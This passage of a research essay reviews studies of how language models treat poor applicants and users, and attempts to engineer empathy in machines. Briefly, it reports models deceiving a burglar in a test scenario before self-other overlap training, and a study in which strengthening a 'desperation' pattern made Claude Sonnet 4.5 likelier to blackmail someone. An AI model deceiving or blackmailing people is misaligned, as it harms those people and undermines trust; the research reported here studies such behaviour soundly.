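In a study that did vary applicants' background, poverty was an advantage. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, created 30,000 fictional applicants to American colleges, whose grades, test scores and activities varied with family income roughly as they do in reality. They asked four small open models (Qwen 2, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) to admit or reject the applicants at 60 colleges.

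Good academic results helped most. But among applicants with similar results, those who qualified for a fee waiver, which is mainly for low-income families, had 1.86 to 5.87 times the odds of admission. If an applicant without a waiver had a 20 per cent chance, an otherwise identical applicant with one would have a 32 to 59 per cent chance. The models also favoured applicants who were the first in their family to go to college. Llama rejected almost everyone at this stage, so it is hard to tell which applicants it favoured.

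The models treated poor applicants less favourably when their poverty was only implied. They slightly favoured applicants from richer postcodes and from private schools. Each step up on a five-step scale of neighbourhood income raised the odds of admission by 3 to 8 per cent. A poor applicant who hasn't claimed a waiver could therefore be slightly disadvantaged by her address without getting any credit for her circumstances.

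The models behaved somewhat differently when they had to explain their decisions. According to the paper's abstract, explaining strengthened the preference for poorer applicants, but in its statistical analysis, fee waivers and first-generation status had a weaker effect on the final decisions. Both descriptions have some support. The models often cited hardship as a reason to admit someone, and were more likely to reverse a rejection if the applicant was poor. They also held the lack of hardship against some applicants, which Nghiem and colleagues consider a departure from admissions guidelines. Lukk's models gave only numbers, so they might have divided the money differently if they had to give reasons.

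Models can favour poor students and yet give less to a poor tenant who drinks because the two studies compare different things. A fee waiver shows that a student is poor without suggesting that it is her fault, since people rarely blame a teenager for her parents' income. Her poverty also makes her grades more impressive, because she had less help. Lukk's claimants were all in need, so the models could not favour one of them for being poor, but their accounts differed in how far they were to blame. A judge who always sympathised with blameless hardship would help both the student and the tenant who was laid off, and would hesitate over the tenant who drank.

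This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a single set of models. The models in the admissions study were smaller and older than most of Lukk's, and choosing students differs from giving out emergency money. A direct test would add a line to some applications saying that the family lost its income through the father's drinking, and to others saying that he lost his job because the student had been in trouble with the police. If control matters most, the second line should reduce the advantage of a fee waiver more than the first.

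Results for one model may also be a poor guide to another. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites an audit of decisions that depended directly on social class, in which the rate of biased decisions ranged from 0.4 to 33.8 per cent across leading models.

### Real records from St. Louis

Public offices often work from questionnaires instead of stories, and they may have official rules about who comes first. American homelessness services are supposed to consider vulnerability. Services in St. Louis have used questionnaires to score people on things such as where they sleep and how long they have been without a stable home. Single adults are also asked whether drinking or drug use has ever got them thrown out of a flat or a shelter programme. The form is meant to find the most vulnerable people, so a "yes" counts as a reason to help. By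 this standard, the drinking that cost the tenant money in Lukk's experiment could move her up the queue.

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with ordinary people and with this official system. The first comparison used ten pairs of households that earlier researchers had shown to 458 people online. One household in each pair would get scarce long-term housing with support, and the other would get emergency shelter. Eight models chose between the households in each pair ten times.

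Given only basic facts about the households, such as income, children and disabilities, the models showed no clear principle, and neither had the people. They gave the better housing to the more vulnerable household in some pairs and to the less vulnerable one in others, though each model usually repeated its choice for a given pair. Given only an estimate of how likely each household was to become homeless again, each model had a consistent preference, as people also do. Seven of the eight favoured the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5 favoured the one at higher risk.

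The models' choices resemble those of ordinary people only loosely. Pokharel and colleagues compared patterns and did not report how often a model and a person chose the same household. The models also differed from one another when they were given both the facts and the risk estimate, so a city that switched model suppliers could change who gets housed without changing its policy.

For the second comparison, the researchers used confidential records of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who had sought help between 2021 and 2024. To protect these people's privacy, the researchers used only two small models that could run on their own computers, Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ranking 698 families at once would be hard for a model, so it compared them two at a time. Each run covered about 40 per cent of the possible pairs, or nearly 100,000 comparisons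 for the families.

The researchers used these choices to rank the households, with a method related to the Bradley–Terry formula. It works like a long walk from household to household, in which each step tends to lead to a household the model preferred to the current one. The households the walk visits most often rank highest.

They ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

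| Group | Two runs of Llama | Two runs of DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top in one run could easily be in the middle in the next, though nothing in its file had changed. The reasons seemed to shift too. Among families, living in a car counted slightly one way in Llama's first run and more strongly the other way in its second. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings, which could matter to someone like the tenant who left a letter unopened. A blank on a form may mean that she was ashamed or tired, or that the interviewer skipped the question.

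The rankings correlated only weakly with the official scores, between −0.20 and 0.22. We can't infer much from this alone about what the models value, because rankings this inconsistent can't closely match any others. But all six of Llama's correlations with the main official questionnaire were negative, meaning it tended slightly to give lower rankings to the people the city considers most vulnerable.

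The instructions may be partly responsible. The models had to choose which household to prioritise for the better housing, and the instructions mentioned need but did not say that the most vulnerable should come first. A model might have judged that the housing would do more good for a family with fewer problems, as most of the models in the first comparison seemed to do when given the risk estimates. Pokharel and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that caseworkers with discretion also sometimes favoured less vulnerable households.

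Caseworkers' actual decisions did not closely follow the official scores either. Among single adults, the main official score ranked a randomly chosen person who received intensive housing help above a randomly chosen person who did not about 69 per cent of the time, compared with about 62 per cent for Llama and 51 or 52 per cent for DeepSeek. For families and young people, the scores and the models all did little better than chance, at between 51 and 57 per cent. Who got housing also depended on whether a suitable place was available that day. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire as biased and too simple, so disagreeing with it is not necessarily a mistake.

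Lukk's models were much more consistent, but their task was easier. They read short stories in which one fact pointed clearly toward blame, while the models in St. Louis had to weigh dozens of answers, many of them conflicting. Lukk's models were also newer and mostly larger, so one can't tell how much of the difference comes from the easier task. An office that wants to use a model could run last year's applications through it twice and count how many people cross the cut-off for help.

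### Right and wrong, seen from below

SilverSpoon, a collection of 3,000 moral dilemmas involving underprivileged people, can be used to test whether models judge poor people by poor people's own standards. For each dilemma, annotators from the lower and upper ends of the social scale judged whether a person had done the right thing, given the circumstances. The two groups disagreed on 41.7 per cent of the dilemmas. When its creators tested text-generating models in 2024, the models' judgments aligned with those of the upper group.

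Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to "decision models", a newer kind of system that returns a choice or a probability instead of text. Companies offer these models for jobs such as sorting requests and moderating content, often with nobody checking each answer, and one already scores job candidates. Five of the eight models tested leaned toward the lower group's judgements.

This doesn't make them more lenient. The lower group condemned the person in 64.1 per cent of the dilemmas and the upper group in 55.0 per cent, so a model that condemned everyone would agree with the lower group more often. Poorer annotators may have been stricter because they had faced similar choices and decided differently. Similarly, a charity that asked tenants who had once been in arrears to write the rules for its hardship fund might find that they were strict about applicants who drank.

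## Are poor users answered as well as rich ones?

The tenant can ask a language model for advice even if she never applies to a fund that uses one. Good advice to her takes nothing away from anyone else, so the model doesn't need to judge whether she deserves it, and it might be expected to answer her as well as it would a rich person. Several audits have tested this by varying only who seems to be asking.

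### How a model can tell who is asking

*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) sorts the clues to a user's identity into three types. The clearest is a direct statement, such as "I clean offices", "I left school at 16" or "I live on £900 a month". A name or a neighbourhood can suggest class indirectly, and so can dialect and writing style. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations, so if a user mentions her wages once, they may still affect the answers she gets months later.

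There is some evidence that models infer users' traits. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained simple classifiers to read a user's age, gender and ethnicity from the numbers inside a Llama model. The classifiers did well, but only on invented conversations that the model had been instructed to write with signs of those traits. Real users probably reveal less. Abeliuk and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which models had difficulty inferring such traits from realistic conversations, although the topic of a conversation could serve as a proxy for the user's group.

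Writing style alone seems to reveal little about class. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 3,700 Reddit posts from two sets of communities, one about topics such as poverty and frugality and the other about expensive hobbies such as golf and sailing. Posts in the first set used more verbs, pronouns and adverbs, and posts in the second used longer words. But the average reading difficulty was 7.04 school grades for the first set and 7.18 for the second, a gap far too small to infer a writer's class from a single message. Some of the differences in style may also reflect topic rather than class, since people of any class are likely to write "I" more often when discussing debt than when discussing sailing.

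Bassignana and colleagues then gave four models the first 25 words of each post and asked them to write the rest. The models only partly matched each group's style. When the researchers added that the writer was of lower or higher status, the models exaggerated some of the differences, for example by using shorter words for the lower-status group than its members did. A stated income may therefore affect an answer more than anything the model could infer from the user's writing.

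### Job advice for Byron and Agustín

In their own audit, Abeliuk and colleagues signaled users' status only through names. They built 118 full names from first names and surnames that earlier Chilean research had linked to high or low status. The low-status men were all called Byron, with surnames such as Quilapan, and the high-status men were all called Agustín, with surnames such as Errazuriz. Each message began with "My name is" in Spanish, followed by one of 27 requests for advice, such as how to get promoted or what to do in a custody case.

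The researchers sent these messages to GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models. Software counted cautious words such as "perhaps" and emphatic words such as "definitely", and classified each reply's tone as positive, neutral or negative. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. A reply scored well if it gave concrete steps, left no important gaps, and included specifics such as names, amounts and deadlines.

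Most differences were small and could be due to chance. The clearest were in GPT-4o mini's advice about work, where replies to high-status names scored 0.26 standard deviations higher for helpfulness. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reply to a high-status user would score higher than one to a low-status user about 57 per cent of the time. Replies to high-status users also contained more about networks, while those to low-status users used words such as "exceptional" and "success" more often. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that the model gave low-status users more tentative and supportive advice, and kept its assertive advice for high-status users.

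The measurements only partly support this conclusion. Replies to low-status users contained more cautious words, but also more emphatic ones, which are the opposite of tentative. Replies to high-status users were more positive in tone, by 0.48 standard deviations, so it isn't clear that low-status users got warmer replies.

The evidence for the helpfulness gap is also weak. The researchers tested nine subject areas without correcting for the number of tests. After a standard correction, the helpfulness gap would no longer be statistically significant, though the gap in tone would be. When people scored a sample of the replies for helpfulness, their scores hardly agreed (the average correlation was about 0.15). The helpfulness gap appeared among women but not men.

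The other two models behaved differently in advice about work. Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward low-status names, and the newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant effect in tone. Most of the low-status surnames are also of Eastern European or Mapuche origin (the Mapuche are Chile's largest Indigenous people), so GPT-4o mini may have been responding to either class or ethnicity.

### When is a simpler answer a worse one?

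In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) told four models each user's status explicitly, using 100 profiles of Indian students and 100 of American students. The profiles gave details such as income, college, gender, disability, and caste or race. The models then explained mathematics and science problems to each student.

Income affected the answers more often than any other characteristic in all four models and both countries, while caste and race seldom did. For example, when GPT-4o-mini explained problems from India's engineering entrance exam, its explanations averaged grade 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones, a gap of 0.43 grade levels. For American students, the gap on the same problems was 0.61.

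A grade level describes the wording of an explanation, not the mathematics in it. Gupta and colleagues averaged three readability formulas, including the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade level = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Such a formula doesn't measure how useful an answer is, as two invented answers to the tenant show. "Ask the council for emergency help before Friday. Bring the landlord's letter and your last payslip" has 16 words, 25 syllables and two sentences, which puts it at about grade 6. "There are many organisations that may be able to offer support to people in your situation" also has 16 words, but its 28 syllables and single sentence put it at about grade 11. The grade 6 answer is much more useful because it tells the tenant what to do and by when.

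A simpler answer is worse when it leaves out something the user needs. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 explains a circuit problem to two Indian students. One is rich, lives in a big city and attends an IIT, one of India's elite engineering institutes, while the other is poor, rural and disabled, and attends a state college. The first student's explanation is written at a grade 18.66 reading level and reaches the correct answer, 60 degrees. The second student's is written at grade 8.42 and devotes so much space to what a lamp and a capacitor do that it hits the length limit before finishing.

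The harder explanation isn't good teaching either. Both explanations find the capacitor's voltage by subtracting the lamp's voltage from the supply's, and get 100 volts. This method doesn't work for alternating current, and the correct figure is about 173 volts. The mistake doesn't affect the final step, so the rich student still gets the right answer but is misled about how circuits work.

Gupta and colleagues make no claim about which grade level of explanation teaches best, and short sentences that cover every step would probably help rich students too. Choosing the level by income is harder to defend. Students at an IIT have passed a very competitive exam, which is good evidence that they can follow a demanding explanation. Yet IIT students from lower castes with low or middle incomes got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than those given to high-income classmates from privileged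 castes.

The study's design may have widened these gaps. The researchers asked for an explanation for a particular student, which encourages a model to use every detail in the profile. The difference might be smaller for a student who had only mentioned her family's income in an earlier conversation.

### More warmth for less educated patients

Simple wording is usually good in medicine. Major American health organisations want material for patients to be at or below a sixth-grade reading level, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *The Biased Oracle*. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write short speeches in which a doctor tells a patient about a diagnosis, such as obesity or pancreatic cancer. The 156 imaginary patients differed in age, gender, region of origin and education.

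Claude's speeches averaged about grade 6.8 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale for patients with a high-school education or less, and 12.1 for patients with medical degrees. GPT-4o's averages were 8.3 and 11.2. In this case, the less educated patients got text closer to the recommended level.

The less educated patients also got more emotional warmth. GPT-4o and Claude each rated how much every speech seemed to share the patient's feelings, on a scale from 1 to 3. Claude's speeches to the less educated patients scored higher than its speeches to the medically trained ones, by 0.50 points in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.46 in Claude's own. For GPT-4o's speeches, the gap was 0.30 in its own ratings but only 0.08 in Claude's, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Ratings for understanding the patient's situation were high for everyone.

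This difference is not necessarily a bias, because a model could reasonably guess that a doctor who learns she has cancer may want to hear about treatment first. The study is also weak evidence about poverty, because it varied education and not income. All the children were in the least educated group, and GPT-4o rated speeches to children as warmer than those to most adults, so some of the education gap may be due to age.

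The models' warmth ratings are doubtful. GPT-4o and Claude agreed only weakly about which speeches were warm. Four members of the research team also rated some of GPT-4o's speeches to less educated patients, and found those to African women less warm than those to European women. Neither model's ratings showed a significant difference between these two groups. A developer who relied on model ratings to check for equal warmth could miss a gap that people notice.

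### 315 kinds of user

*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (Malik, Karnaze and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of users but didn't vary income or education. It combined ages, genders and cultures into 315 user descriptions. Four models read 300 people's accounts of emotional experiences, each with one of these descriptions attached, and had to name the emotion and write a reply.

The descriptions changed both the emotions the models named and how empathic their replies were. For instance, the models tended to attribute weaker emotions to users from a "Confucian" culture. But a trait often had less effect when the description included others. When the only information was that the user was 55 or over, Llama 3 scored 0.667 lower, on a scale from 0 to 2, for exploring feelings the user had not mentioned. When the description also gave a gender and a culture, age made almost no difference.

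Malik and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that of Gupta and colleagues, who found that disadvantages accumulate and that their most privileged and most marginalised students were 2.55 grade levels apart. The two teams measured different things, and both could be right. But Malik and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful with experiments that change a single fact about a user. A chatbot may have many other facts about a real tenant, and her income could matter less among them.

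### The same benefit question, a different answer

Kearney and colleagues took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots, and added the same new questions to the end of each. Some of the questions gave all the facts needed to decide whether the user qualified for an American government benefit. The model had to answer yes or no, so tone played no part in the answer.

The earlier conversation had no bearing on the correct answer, but it changed the answers of both models tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible. The average gaps were small, probably no more than a percentage point or two, but some people who are wrongly told they don't qualify will never apply.

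This result is about gender and may not hold for class. The researchers had data on users' education and employment, but not their incomes. The result doesn't show that writing style was responsible, because the earlier conversations also differed in topic and some users may have stated who they were.

The same group did not always get the less favourable answers. On questions about legal rights, Llama 3 gave favourable answers to women more often than to men. A woman might do slightly worse than a man when asking whether she qualified for help with her rent, but slightly better when asking whether her landlord could evict her.

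### Can a kinder reply be a less useful one?

Suppose the tenant writes that she cleans offices, can't pay Friday's rent and is frightened. A kind reply might tell her that anyone would be scared, that she is not alone, and that local organisations may be able to support her. A better one could be just as kind and also name the emergency housing payment she qualifies for, give the Thursday deadline for the form, and list the papers to attach. (The payment and the deadline are invented.) She might find both replies equally caring, but only the second gives her a good chance of keeping the flat.

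Suppose a management consultant with the same debt gets the second reply, while she gets the first. She receives as much sympathy as he does but less help. She would have trouble noticing, because she never sees his reply.

The audits give some reason to worry that poor users get worse answers. GPT-4o mini gave low-status Chileans encouraging words and slightly less helpful job advice, and the less educated patients got more warmth. Ibrahim's warm models made more mistakes, which suggests that a model that becomes warmer toward someone who seems poor and worried might also become less accurate.

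But none of these studies shows that poor users get more warmth and less help. Yao and colleagues measured warmth but not whether the patient would know what to do next. The warmer speeches were also easier to read, which is a kind of help. Gupta and colleagues measured how difficult the wording was, and Kearney and colleagues recorded yes-or-no answers, so neither measured warmth.

Only Abeliuk and colleagues measured something like both warmth and helpfulness in the same replies. GPT-4o mini's job advice was both more positive and more helpful for high-status names, the opposite of the feared pattern. Positive tone is an imperfect measure of warmth, though, because a reply that acknowledges someone's fear may count as negative.

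The evidence better supports the weaker claim that a reply's warmth is a poor guide to its usefulness. A housing charity therefore shouldn't judge how well its chatbot serves poor tenants by how kind it sounds. It could send the chatbot the same question many times, from a cleaner and from a consultant, and count how often the replies to each name the right payment and deadline. The replies should sometimes differ, because the cleaner's income may qualify her for a payment that the consultant can't get.

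## Could a machine be built so that another's suffering moves it?

A housing charity can check whether its chatbot names the right payment for a cleaner who is behind on rent, but only for the questions it thought to ask. For other questions, much depends on whether the chatbot has something like a good caseworker's motive. In a machine, that would be an internal state that tracks the tenant's suffering and leads the machine to act to reduce it. Whether the machine would have to feel anything is a separate question. Some researchers think a motive like this could appear by accident when a machine learns from reward, and others have tried to build one.

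### Empathy as a mistake in learning

In 2023 Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, argued that empathy follows from the way mammals learn, so it did not have to evolve for its social benefits. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for AI safety, quotes the argument's central passage in his reply, *Against empathy-by-default* (2024).

In Millidge's account, the brain builds a rich picture of the world but receives only a few crude reward signals. Because no animal can try every situation to learn how rewarding it is, the brain learns a reward model, which predicts the reward of a new situation from its resemblance to familiar ones. An efficient picture of the world represents a burnt hand in much the same way whether it is one's own or someone else's. A reward model that has learned to predict something bad from one's own burns will therefore mistakenly predict something bad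 from other people's too.

A toy model shows how this could happen. It is only an illustration, and no brain or AI system is this simple. Describe each event by three features, each of which is 1 or 0: whether someone is in pain, whether that someone is oneself, and whether they belong to one's own group. The predicted reward is a weighted sum:

predicted reward = a × pain + b × self + c × group

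Suppose the system has learned only from its own pain, which has the features (1, 1, 1) and a reward of −1. Any three weights that add up to −1 fit this experience. Many learning methods tend to produce small weights, and the set with the smallest sum of squares is −1/3 each. With these weights, the system predicts a reward of −2/3 for pain in another member of its group, (1, 0, 1), and −1/3 for pain in an outsider, (1, 0, 0). It therefore has partial empathy that nobody designed, and this empathy is twice as strong for the group as for outsiders.

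Byrnes thinks the mistake can't last. Tofu and feta look alike, but liking one doesn't make adults like the other. A child who likes tofu may look forward to her first piece of feta, but her expectation changes with the first bite. Likewise, a baby who enjoys hugs may briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but watching brings her no touch, so her brain soon learns to expect nothing from it.

In the toy model, the system now sees others in pain and learns that their pain causes it none. The outsider's case forces the weight on pain to 0, and the group member's case then forces the weight on group to 0. Only the weights (0, −1, 0) correctly predict the system's own pain, so both kinds of empathy disappear.

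These weights have the absurd effect that the system now predicts −1 merely for being itself, whether or not it is in pain. To learn that painless moments carry no penalty either, it needs a fourth feature, which is 1 only when the pain is its own. Byrnes makes the same point about brains. A world model detailed enough to be useful has to distinguish my eating tofu from your eating it, and the reward model can then value the two differently. He thinks an overlap in meaning remains, because people still use what they know of their own happiness to understand other people's. But this is cognitive empathy, which a con man also needs to understand his victims.

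One reader of Byrnes's post suggested that empathy might last without any special mechanism when other people's welfare predicts one's own, as it does for a child who depends on her family. Byrnes replied that he would expect the child to unlearn this once she became financially independent, just as he stopped thinking of driving as forbidden once he was old enough to drive. If he is right, such empathy lasts only toward people whose welfare still predicts one's own reward. For an AI system trained on human ratings, those are the people who rate its replies, not the tenant whose file it scores for a hardship fund.

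Byrnes's argument applies less well to language models than to brains. A brain keeps learning, but developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights before release, so a mistaken concern for others could survive if training didn't correct it. Millidge's argument also applies poorly to language models, because it starts from a creature that burns its own hand, and a language model has no obvious equivalent.

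### What keeps human sympathy going?

Byrnes accepts that people care about one another. He thinks the brain must have a specific mechanism that keeps sympathy from being unlearned, and he proposed one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Byrnes starts from fear of spiders. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to the sight of a spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes and feel better. He therefore thinks a learned predictor feeds into the reward signal, so that just believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant. Because the belief keeps producing real displeasure, later learning has no mistake to correct.

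Sympathy works similarly in his account. When someone thinks of another person, a signal deep in the brain briefly turns attention away from her own bodily feelings. Any trace of feeling that arises at that moment therefore reflects how the other person seems to feel, and the brain turns it into a reward or a punishment. Two other settings determine the result, which in simplified form is:

sympathy reward = (+1 for a friend, −1 for an enemy) × importance × how the person seems to feel

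Suppose the tenant's distress counts as −10. An onlooker who sees her as a friend and as fully important to him (a weight of 1) also gets −10, which gives him a reason to help. If she seems unimportant to him (a weight of 0.2), he gets only −2. If he sees her as an enemy, he gets +10 and enjoys her trouble.

This would explain a lot, including the pleasure Cikara's participants took in their rivals' mishaps. But Byrnes's evidence for the circuit is mostly indirect, and he calls this part of his account speculative. He cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly toward them, but admits that a simpler mechanism could produce the same behaviour, such as a reward for hearing another rat's happy squeak.

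There are evolutionary reasons why sympathy depends on friendship and importance, but a designer who copied the circuit could leave out that dependence, which makes the proposal attractive to engineers.

### Treating "you" and "Bob" alike

The most developed attempt to engineer something like empathy in language models draws on a different idea from neuroscience, that people empathise when their brains represent themselves and others in similar ways. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to represent themselves and others more similarly and tested whether this made the models less deceptive.

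They used pairs of unfinished sentences. One began "You have the goal of stealing" some item and went on to suggesting a room "to yourself", and its partner said the same about Bob. The researchers fed both to the model and compared the numbers that each produced at one chosen layer. They then adjusted the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two sets:

loss = (1/n) × [(a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²]

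Here a₁ to aₙ are the numbers for "you" and b₁ to bₙ the numbers for Bob. In the test, the model was in a house with a burglar called Bob, and both of them wanted to steal the same expensive object. Bob asked which room it was in. These are the shares of deceptive answers:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

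Simply asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When Bob had seen the object in a different place, the two smaller models always named the place where Bob would look, and the largest did so 95 per cent of the time. The two larger models also stopped deceiving in a new treasure-hunt scenario, but Mistral still deceived in 99.7 per cent of cases.

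It is less clear that overlap was responsible in every model. In Gemma, the measure of overlap that the researchers used for the other two models did not change on average. They then tried a different set of layers and found an increase, but this is weaker evidence because they had not chosen those layers in advance.

Byrnes found the main result unsurprising. A model that recommends the valuable room to itself, and then learns to process "Bob" like "yourself", will recommend that room to Bob. He also doubted that the method would help with realistic deception, such as flattering a user who is wrong. Mike Vaiana, one of the method's developers, answered that the training sentences don't mention any particular rooms and that the loss pulls both representations toward each other. He would have expected a mixture of honest and deceptive answers, but honest answers predominated in every model.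 He conceded that his team had not compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning or shown that the new behaviour generalises robustly. He also agreed that complete overlap would destroy a model's abilities. For example, a model has to distinguish itself from the tenant to help fill in her form.

Vaiana may be right about honesty, but nobody suffers in these scenarios, and the honest answer helps a burglar. A model that told the tenant what it would tell itself might give her better advice than one that flattered her, but her eviction might still not affect its decisions.

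A second experiment by the same team is even further from empathy. Two simulated agents moved around a space with a real goal and a fake one. Only the blue agent knew which was which, and it earned a reward for luring the red agent to the fake one. Carauleanu and colleagues trained the blue agent so that its internal activity with the red agent in view resembled its activity with the red agent out of view. It then behaved much like an agent with no reason to deceive. But this training teaches the blue agent to respond less to the red agent's presence. Ignoring someone can be a way to stop deceiving him, but it wouldn't help the poor man Smith describes, whom others already ignore.

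*Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the overlap method "primarily intuition-driven" and proposes a more systematic framework. It also points out that the overlap method depends on correctly identifying which activity inside a model represents the self and which represents others.

### Giving a machine something to lose

A designer can try to give a machine its own equivalent of being hurt. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man simulated agents that had to keep an internal quantity, such as energy, within safe limits, much as a body maintains its temperature. In one version, which corresponds to cognitive empathy, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, which corresponds to affective empathy, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own. The agents learned to help only when their partner's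 state affected their own.

That is what one would expect of agents that care only about their own state. An agent that gets hungry when its partner does will feed the partner out of self-interest, but an agent that only knows its partner is hungry has no reason to act. Still, the experiment shows what it takes to answer Byrnes's objection. The partner's distress actually makes the agent's own state worse, so further learning confirms the empathy instead of removing it.

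Leonardo Christov-Moore and his colleagues made a broader case for such designs in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to read emotions and display the right response, but leaves out affect. They warned that this could produce machines that behave like sociopaths, and proposed making machines themselves vulnerable as the remedy. Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio had expressed a similar worry more bluntly in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* (2021), writing, "All machines by default are psychopaths."

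The comparison is too harsh if it means that only shared feeling can make a system behave well. Bloom's calm doctors show that people, at least, can behave well without it. Vulnerability may also be dangerous. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that living things have values because they must constantly keep themselves alive. He thinks language models have no motive to harm people because they take their goals from users and have no drive of their own to survive or compete for resources. If he is right, a designer who made a machine vulnerable to make it kind would also give it a reason to put itself first.

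Heylighen thinks language models can do without such drives because they absorb human values from text, and that the real task is to make sure they apply these values intelligently. This eases the worry that machines might want to dominate people, but it is less reassuring about poverty, since human text contains both the duty to help the poor and contempt for them. His premise is also open to question, because a model with no body to maintain might still acquire lasting tendencies through training, and those could work like motives.

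### Emotions inside language models

Researchers can look for such tendencies by examining the numbers inside a model as it reads and writes. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did this with a small Llama model and 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. For example, the description "I just got laid off from my job" is labeled "sad".

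A simple classifier given the numbers from the model's eleventh layer identified the right emotion for 63.6 per cent of new descriptions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A classifier given only the words scored 54.6 per cent, which means much of the information was available without the model.

The model then wrote 200 short replies to other messages, giving the emotional parts of a message 1.89 times as much attention per word as the rest. Bollepally and colleagues caution that such attention doesn't show what caused the reply. They also used the model's own internal patterns to identify the emotional parts, so the ratio partly compares the model with itself.

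Finally, they measured how closely the messages and the replies matched the internal pattern for the user's emotion. The average similarity fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. It fell most when users were angry or furious, and rose slightly when they were grateful. The measure doesn't distinguish a composed reply from an indifferent one, so the drop could reflect tact, since furious users don't want furious replies, or a failure to carry the user's feelings through to the answer.

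Researchers have to change such patterns to learn whether they affect what a model does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), Ala Tak and colleagues altered the patterns for judgements such as who was responsible for an event, and the emotions the models inferred changed accordingly. This is evidence about cognitive empathy, because it concerns how a model works out what someone feels.

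Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that strengthening a pattern associated with desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. So a pattern that represents an emotion can influence what a model does, as a motive would. But the desperation in that scenario concerned the model's own predicament. A similar test of concern for another person would weaken the pattern for the tenant's fear while leaving her message unchanged. If the model then stopped pointing out a deadline she hadn't asked about, its representation of her fear would have been part of the reason it mentioned the deadline before.

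### Would an engineered motive reach the poor?

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) lists reasons people may not sympathize with someone who is suffering. They may not pay attention to him or see him as a person. They may see him as an enemy, think he is unimportant, or believe he is doing fine. Poor people can face all of these reactions. Many people notice their manager's mood more than the office cleaner's, because only the manager can affect their lives.

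Byrnes adds that people have a motive to cause these failures. Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and looking away ends that feeling faster than helping does. He thinks one reason people don't always look away is that they like to be seen as compassionate. This fits the behavior of the students who avoided a homeless man's more moving appeal when helping him would demand a lot of them.

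A machine need not inherit all of this. Its designer can make it read every application, give everyone's suffering the same importance and respond no differently to enemies. It pays no taxes, so it has no reason to treat people on benefits as rivals. In these respects, an engineered motive could extend across social classes more easily than a human one.

Much would depend on the cases it learned from. Suppose the designer of the toy system makes other people's pain cost it half as much as its own. The results differ according to whose pain appears in training:

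| Others whose pain appears in training | Weights (pain, self, group) | Cost of a group member's pain | Cost of an outsider's pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group members only | (−1/4, −1/2, −1/4) | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Group members and outsiders | (−1/2, −1/2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The designer in the first row never meant to value outsiders less. But if a company drew its examples of suffering from the troubles of people like its own staff, such as a cancelled flight or a bad performance review, the system might give the tenant's trouble less weight only because the examples included nothing like it.

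A fair weight also doesn't help if the system misjudges how much someone is suffering. When Hou's smaller Llama model played a member of one group, it predicted weaker feelings in members of other groups. A motive built on such predictions would be too weak for those people, even if the designer had given everyone equal weight. It would also miss people who hide their distress, as Smith thought the poor do, and anyone willing to exaggerate theirs could manipulate it.

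Designs that treat others like oneself have a related weakness. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), which Carauleanu and colleagues mention as an earlier method, describes an agent that considers another's position as if it were its own. Byrnes warns that human sympathy can go wrong when people want for others what they would like themselves. One person's wishes are a worse guide to another's needs the more their circumstances differ. For example, a homeowner who imagines being behind on the rent may think a tenant in that position should move somewhere cheaper, because the homeowner could afford the deposit.

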